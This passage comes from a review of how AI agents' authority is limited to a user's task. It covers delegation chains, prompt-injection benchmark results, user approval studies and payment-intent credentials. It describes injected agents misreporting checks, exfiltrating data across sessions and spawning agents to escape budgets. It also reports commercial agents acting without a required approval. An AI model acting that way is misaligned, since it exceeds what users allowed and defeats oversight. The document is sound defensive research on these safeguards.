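Suppose the employee's ceiling for Dana's complaint lets the assistant read her record, draft a reply and send her one message. At first, the assistant can only read and draft. It can send the message once the draft passes a check. However persuasive it is, it can't send mail to the courier unless the employee grants new permission.

The check helps only if the assistant can't influence it. If the assistant runs the check itself, the planted line may lead it to report a pass. Zhang and Zhang conclude that such a check may usually reduce the authority in use, but that the only guaranteed limit is still the full ceiling. A tighter guarantee requires evidence from something the session can't control, such as an independent evaluator or a person's fresh approval.

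Their proof runs much like the argument behind Zhu and Wang's guarantees. If an independent monitor checks every action, and no action does more than the monitor expects, every real effect stays within the ceiling:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ authority in use ⊆ ceiling

The proof doesn't stop data from flowing between two permitted actions. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model and haven't yet measured how often the problem occurs or how much interruption their solution would cause.

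### When the agent or the task has changed

A ceiling also doesn't show whether the employee would still want the grant to apply. She approved an assistant with particular tools and memories for a particular kind of work, and any of these may change while the grant is active. Zhang and Zhang therefore attach a list of acceptable changes to each grant. If any other change occurs, the system suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is within the ceiling.

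For example, the list might let the assistant remember Dana's preferred greeting but not gain access to a new translation service. If an administrator connects one halfway through the task, the assistant has to stop, even if its next step is only to save a draft. The service might send Dana's details to another company, which the employee never considered when she approved the task.

Moving from drafting to sending also counts as a change, even though the model, its tools and its instructions stay the same. Agentic JWT's hash would therefore miss it, but its workflow check could catch it if somebody had registered drafting and sending as separate steps. Choosing which changes suspend the grant is a compromise between constantly asking the employee to approve it again and risking that it may outlast the conditions under which she gave it.

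### Passing part of the task to another agent

An assistant may also hand work to other agents, each of which needs some authority. In the OAuth Mission draft, a permission can't pass to another agent unless the approved Authority Set allows it. For instance, the Authority Set may allow the invoice agent to let another AI agent read invoices but not post journal entries. It can also limit how many times a permission passes from agent to agent, although that doesn't limit how many agents may receive it directly.

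Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a stricter system, the Agentic Principal Chain, that combines narrowing with a memory of earlier actions. Each agent has a set of resources, a set of action types, a set of data classifications and a list of forbidden combinations. When one agent delegates to another, the system works out the new agent's authority like this:

- resources = parent's resources ∩ resources for the new agent's role
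- action types = parent's action types ∩ action types for that role
- data classifications = parent's classifications ∩ classifications for that role
- forbidden combinations = parent's list ∪ list for that role

The first three can only shrink, and the last can only grow. Muruaga proves that the set of resources a compromised agent could affect never grows from one agent to the next. This holds only if each new agent also inherits the record of how much of the chain's risk budget earlier agents have used. Otherwise, an agent could escape the limit by creating another agent with a fresh budget.

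The person who starts the session also declares an intent, which lists the permitted resources and action types. Muruaga's Proposition 4.1 concerns its effect. Write Ψ for the declared intent and S for an agent's existing scope, with R for resources and A for action types. Then:

if R(Ψ) ⊆ R(S) and A(Ψ) ⊆ A(S), every action that Ψ admits is also one that S admits

The system checks both conditions before the session starts, so a declared intent can only narrow the agent's scope. If the employee declares that she only wants a draft, no agent in the chain can send mail for that task, even if its role normally allows it.

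The proposition doesn't cover the rules against forbidden combinations, which a declared intent can loosen. If the declaration explicitly authorizes both actions in a forbidden pair, Muruaga lets it override the ban on that pair. This would let the assistant write to every customer whose order slipped this week, which Parkinson and colleagues' system would refuse unless an exception were made. But it also removes the protection against copying one customer's record into another customer's message. The declaration is fixed before the session starts, so the planted line can't trigger the override, but an overly broad declaration can.

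For the Dana task, the memory covers the whole chain of agents. If the query agent has read a record, the system can refuse to let the sending agent mail somebody. This closes the gap that using a coordinator would otherwise create.

### Tests of the chain

Muruaga tested the system on existing security benchmarks. For InjecAgent, software checked without running a model whether the system would block each attack. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, to simulate a model that an attacker fully controls.

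| Benchmark and attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75 to 100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system did best against attacks that need two steps, such as reading data and then sending it. Many of the direct-harm attacks succeeded because they needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. If a task involves creating a calendar entry, for example, a system that checks only action types can't distinguish an attacker's entry from the user's. Muruaga leaves it to other tools to check the arguments of individual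 calls.

The perfect scores also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent. Each set of benchmark tasks needed three to nine forbidden pairs, and some also needed rules about longer sequences. A company would have to write its own list and might not discover a missing pair until an attacker used it.

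The protection also reduced the number of user tasks the agent completed. Across 949 combinations of a user task and an attack, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions.

These benchmarks mainly test the forbidden combinations and the declared intent. Muruaga tested delegation with 99 scenarios, using chains of two to eight steps. The system correctly allowed 23 and refused 76. These results are good evidence that the code implements its rules, but they don't show how often real chains of agents would need authority that the rules remove.

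The memory also ends with the session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read data in one session and sent it in a second, and the system allowed it. Dana's complaint could easily extend over several sessions, especially if the assistant keeps notes between them. A company could try to keep the history under the Mission's identifier, which lasts as long as the task does, but that history wouldn't cover notes the assistant carries into a different task.

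## Can anyone confirm that the ceiling matches what the user meant?

Every method of limiting an agent to its task depends on a description of that task. In the office, the description could come from the employee, the assistant, an administrator who writes rules for all staff, or software that infers what the employee wants. If the description is wrong, a gateway will enforce the wrong limits as strictly as it would the right ones.

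### Who can state the intent

| Source | What it knows | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | What she wants for Dana | She may leave things out or approve a request without reading it |
| The assistant | Its plan and everything it has read | Planted text may have changed the plan |
| An administrator | The company's rules and which data is sensitive | The rules date from before today's task |
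| An inferring system | The request, its context and her earlier decisions | Earlier decisions may not suit this case |

The assistant has the most information about the next step, but the planted line can change its explanation as easily as its actions. Users have noticed the problem even without an attack. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use AI agents, and 62.6 per cent reported doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

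Planted text can't change an administrator's rules, but the same rules apply to every user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist service and too loose for one who never wants to share the details.

Software can try to adapt to each person instead. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a user study of how people make permission decisions, intended to help a system make those decisions for them. Such a system could generalise too far. If the employee lets the assistant refund one customer, she hasn't agreed to let it refund the next. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

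Because the four sources have different weaknesses, a system can combine them. The administrator sets the outer limit, the employee states the task, the inferring system fills in the details, and the assistant only proposes calls. But only the employee can confirm that the details match what she wanted, so the system has to ask her at some point.

### How agents ask for permission

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. They classified each by how the user specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from that, and how it enforces them. Each stage has a range of options:

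| Stage | Least user control | Most user control |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | The user can't state a policy | The user can write any policy, even a program |
| Deriving | The system takes no user input | The user's policy is the internal rule |
| Enforcing | The system relies on the agent to comply | The user judges each action as it happens |

Most of the designs discussed so far, such as Conseca and Progent, fall between these extremes.

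Twelve of the 21 systems try to reduce the user's effort, usually by accepting plain language or predicting the policy. Eleven give policies a formal basis, and twelve enforce them deterministically, counting those that ask the user to judge each action. None does all three, but Michael and Roesner think one system could, since several already combine two. None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

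The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four relied at least partly on asking the user about individual actions. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controlled a remote browser with no permission settings, so it could open Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required.

One of their tests closely resembles the Dana task. They set the Claude chatbot's permission for a mail tool to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The setting's name suggests that the user will be asked, though an employee who had just requested a draft might well be pleased with the result. The only other options were to always allow the tool or block it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handled this more openly, with an automatic review that was off by default and had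 its own switch, although the switch applied to every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since. Their findings are good evidence that a permission screen can mislead users about who makes the decision, but they don't show how often that happens.

### When the user's intent is the wrong standard

So far the user has been an employee whose aims broadly match the company's. Suppose the company now lets customers talk to the assistant directly. Dana wants her money back, the company wants to pay only the refunds it owes, and a thief who claims to be Dana wants her parcel sent to another address.

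If a thief types "change the delivery address on my order", a perfect translator will produce a ceiling that permits exactly that, which matches the user's intent but is still wrong. Michael and Roesner use customer service to distinguish permissions from *intent alignment*, the aim of making an agent follow its user's goals and values. A customer-service agent serves people with conflicting aims, so no one user's intent should be enough to determine what the agent may do. They cite a June 2026 report by journalist Brian Krebs on hackers who used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts.

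The narrowing rule works here only if the company chooses the correct static authority. An assistant that serves customers should start from what the verified customer may do, not what an employee may do. Dana's request can then narrow her own authority, and the thief's request has nothing to narrow until he proves that he is Dana. Few researchers have worked on this case, and only one of the 21 systems in the survey addresses malicious users.

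### What people do with approval requests

Felt and others found in 2012 that approval was already a weak safeguard on Android phones. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about how they treat requests from agents. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures may be worse.

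About three quarters of them, though, checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 67.3 per cent were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. A system that asked only about such actions would probably get better answers than one that asked about everything.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests. If 93 per cent of the requests are harmless, that approval rate could be right, so it doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether users catch the harmful requests, researchers need to know which ones are harmful.

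In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran such a test with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants judged every action. In the second, a language model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

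| Design | Requests per person | Excessive actions approved, when the system asked | All excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model reviews first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. They also got fewer requests under the third design than under the first, so reducing the number of requests doesn't by itself make people more careful.

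The comparison has some weaknesses. People in the third group saw a request only if their own rule called for one, and Yan recruited some of them after the random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third design's difference from judging every action was statistically reliable, but its difference from the model's review was not. No real money or messages were at stake, and a session of a few minutes can't show what happens after months of clicking.

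Users may also notice that a request exceeds the task and approve it anyway. Across the three designs, participants approved 98 of 109 requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many people might welcome. These users may have been extending the task rather than confirming that the call was part of it. This explanation is less convincing for requests to read private messages, which participants approved in 48 of 101 cases.

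### What an approval has to cover

People can't judge a request that doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request was uninformative. One request showed only the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they show how approval fails but not how often.

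Suppose the assistant asks whether it may refund Dana $20. A useful approval covers four things:

| What the approval covers | In the example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The action | A refund | The assistant treats "resolve the complaint" as permission for a discount too |
| The object | Dana's late order | The money goes to another Dana |
| The limits | $20, once, today | The assistant pays twice, or again next month |
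| What the employee saw | The exact wording on her screen | Nobody can later establish which question she answered |

The system then has to tie these details to the call it executes. If the assistant changes the amount after she clicks, her approval should no longer apply. McGuinness's disclosure hash covers part of the last row, but no record can prove that she read the screen.

Describing consequences in plain words is harder than it looks because someone has to work out what each tool does. Yan tested a language model that labelled tools with kinds of action, based on their names, descriptions and inputs. For 69 of 100 tools it hadn't seen before, its set of labels exactly matched the human reviewers'. In a simulation across all 120 tools in the evaluation set, a "never" rule based on the model's labels let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

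A refusal needs a defined scope too. If the employee rejects the $20 refund, she may be objecting to the amount or to refunds altogether. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems let people reject one action without rejecting the whole approach.

### What Verifiable Intent verifies

Payments are the area where companies have gone furthest in tying an approval to a transaction. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is an open specification, still a draft, for purchases by AI agents. Mastercard and Google released it early in the year. It works through a chain of signed credentials:

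1. A credential provider gives the user a credential that identifies her and her payment card and contains the public key of her device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs a second credential for the purchase. If she is present, it contains the final checkout and payment details and lasts about 15 minutes. If she wants the agent to choose, it contains her limits and the agent's key, and lasts between a day and a month.
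3. When the agent has made its choice, it signs one record for the payment network and another for the merchant. A shared hash links the two, and both expire after about five minutes.

One of Mastercard's examples is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The credential binds the user's limits on the amount, the merchant and the permitted items, so the agent can't alter them undetected. Software checks the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase. Descriptive details such as brand, colour and size accompany the credential only as information.

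If the user wants an adult's racket and the agent buys a child's racket for $80, the purchase can still pass the checks on amount, payee and merchant. The chain of signatures proves that the user authorized the agent to spend up to $300 at that shop, but not that she wanted this racket. Mastercard says it aims to provide evidence that an agent acted "within the scope delegated by a human user", which is a more modest claim than the specification's name suggests.

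AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, makes a similar distinction. An *open* mandate contains the user's limits, and a *closed* one authorizes a specific amount for a finalised checkout. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can include permitted payees, an amount range, a budget and conditions for repeated use. A budget would limit the total, which McGuinness's invoice example did not. For the closed mandate, AP2's *Checkout Mandate* specifies a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, which ties the approval to one particular basket.

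These records could settle some arguments after a purchase. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, expects such work to provide "structured, portable evidence of user intent" for disputes. The evidence would be strong if the agent had overspent, but weak if it had bought the wrong size.

### An estimate of intent

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody should describe an agent's understanding of intent as verified. Before a system acts, software can give a definite yes or no on whether the action follows the rules, such as a spending limit. But they argue that any answer to whether the user wants the action is only an estimate.

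Bhatia and Neuman's reason is that a receipt shows whether the agent stayed under $300, but no equivalent record shows what the user had in mind. She can say whether she is happy with the purchase, but her answer may depend on how things turned out or whether complaining is worth the trouble. They conclude that feedback measures what people will tolerate.

They consider Verifiable Intent's cryptography sound but object to the name, which could lead auditors and users to think the harder problem has been solved. They want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain score for intent. The score an action needs should depend mainly on whether it can be reversed. Saving a draft to Dana could go ahead with a fairly low score, while sending it would need a higher one.

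Bhatia and Neuman admit that they don't know how to set these thresholds properly, because checking a threshold requires facts about intent that nobody can observe. If it is too low, the agent does things the user didn't want, and if it is too high, the system keeps asking and people start to approve by reflex.

Their argument against the word "verified" is convincing, but some checks on intent are more certain than others. They define intent as a state of the user's mind, whereas the ceilings in earlier sections start from expressed intent, some of which is clear from the words. Without reading the employee's mind, a reviewer can confirm that "Draft a reply to Dana" is not a request to send anything. Vaguer requests leave more uncertain, and "deal with Dana's complaint" leaves nearly everything uncertain.

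Imperfect evidence can also show that one system is better than another. Noyan's error rates, for example, are meaningful because an independent expert largely confirmed the labels used to score the models. But the employee might have wanted something that neither the labels nor the expert's review captured.

### What Rice's theorem covers

Some researchers go further and treat the problem as mathematically unsolvable. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) appeal to Rice's theorem (H. G. Rice, 1953), which states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. A property is *semantic* if it depends on what a program computes and not on how its code is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

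The property that Shi and colleagues have in mind is that an agent never goes beyond its permissions, whatever input it receives. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose a perfect checker could determine this for any agent before it runs.
2. Take any program and any input. Build an agent that simulates the program on that input and carries out a forbidden deletion only if the program finishes.
3. The checker's verdict on the agent would reveal whether the program ever finishes. No algorithm can determine that for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

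The result holds for arbitrary agents with unlimited time and memory, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. For instance, an assistant with no tool for deleting files can't delete any, however complicated its reasoning. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that must stop after a fixed number of steps, although checking every possible run of a real one would take far too long.

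The theorem is also about predicting behaviour, which a gateway doesn't need to do. In the proof's example, the gateway can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, and nobody has to work out beforehand whether the simulated program will ever finish. Shi and colleagues' proof shows only that nobody can certify every agent in advance, which does not establish their conclusion that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents. If anything, it is a reason to check calls as they happen.

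Another objection is that a harmless-looking step can set up a harmful one, so judging one step at a time isn't enough. This is a problem when every step is permitted, but a rule against certain combinations of steps can refuse the second step without predicting everything the agent will do later.

Bhatia and Neuman mention the theorem but say their claim doesn't depend on it. The theorem applies to properties with an exact definition, such as "never makes a call outside this list". They object that "does what the user wanted" has no such definition. Even a perfect checker would not resolve their objection, because somebody would still have to decide what the list should contain.

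### Ambiguity and excess authority

Sharma and colleagues, who designed PAuth, reply that critics are conflating ambiguous requests with excess authority. In their example, the instruction "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" has only one reasonable meaning, but an ordinary OAuth scope would still permit any transfer, so making tasks clearer doesn't remove the excess authority. For ambiguous requests, they suggest that the agent restate the task and the user confirm it, much as a travel agent reads back an itinerary before booking.

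Task-based limits are useful even though language can be vague. Many requests are clear enough, and for those the limits remove authority that nobody needs. The limits help less with vague requests, because each request has to be translated into one meaning before the servers can enforce it. If the employee's four words about Dana are translated into a task that includes a refund, PAuth will enforce exactly that task, even if the employee didn't mean to ask for a refund.

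The suggested remedy also relies on the user. One of Sharma and colleagues' security assumptions is that she carefully reviews every task before submitting it. Reading one restated task is much easier than judging 18 separate actions, so Yan's results may be too pessimistic here. But half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey didn't claim to read permission requests carefully, and someone who skims the restated task may miss the one wrong phrase.

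### A ceiling without a perfect reading

Another reply is that a ceiling can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what the user meant. Suppose the ceiling for Dana's complaint permits reading her record and orders, saving one draft and refunding up to $20. The employee handling the complaint may have wanted an apology and no refund. If the assistant misunderstands the employee, the company loses at most $20 and the employee has to delete a draft. The employee only has to confirm that she can accept the worst the ceiling allows, not that it captures her meaning.

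That question is much easier and largely avoids Bhatia and Neuman's objection, because the rules for the refund, the draft and the recipient all have definite answers. It works well when the possible harm is small or reversible. It works less well for information, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm of disclosing a diagnosis, and for messages, because nobody can take them back once they are sent.

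It also leaves out the harm a ceiling can cause by stopping the work. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user tells her agent to secure a rental flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, and then the letting agency's agent demands her full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly refuses and ends the process, so the user loses both the deposit and the flat. If she had handled the application herself, she could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

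They propose that a credential which lets an agent incur a cost should also carry instructions for undoing it, such as cancelling a pending charge. This can't recover a deposit that the user has already forfeited, so they want the system, before it stops, to show her what the agent has completed and what she stands to lose, and let her choose. The right person would then decide when it matters most. But she may be asleep or offline when the agency makes its demand, and then someone must have decided beforehand which loss to accept.
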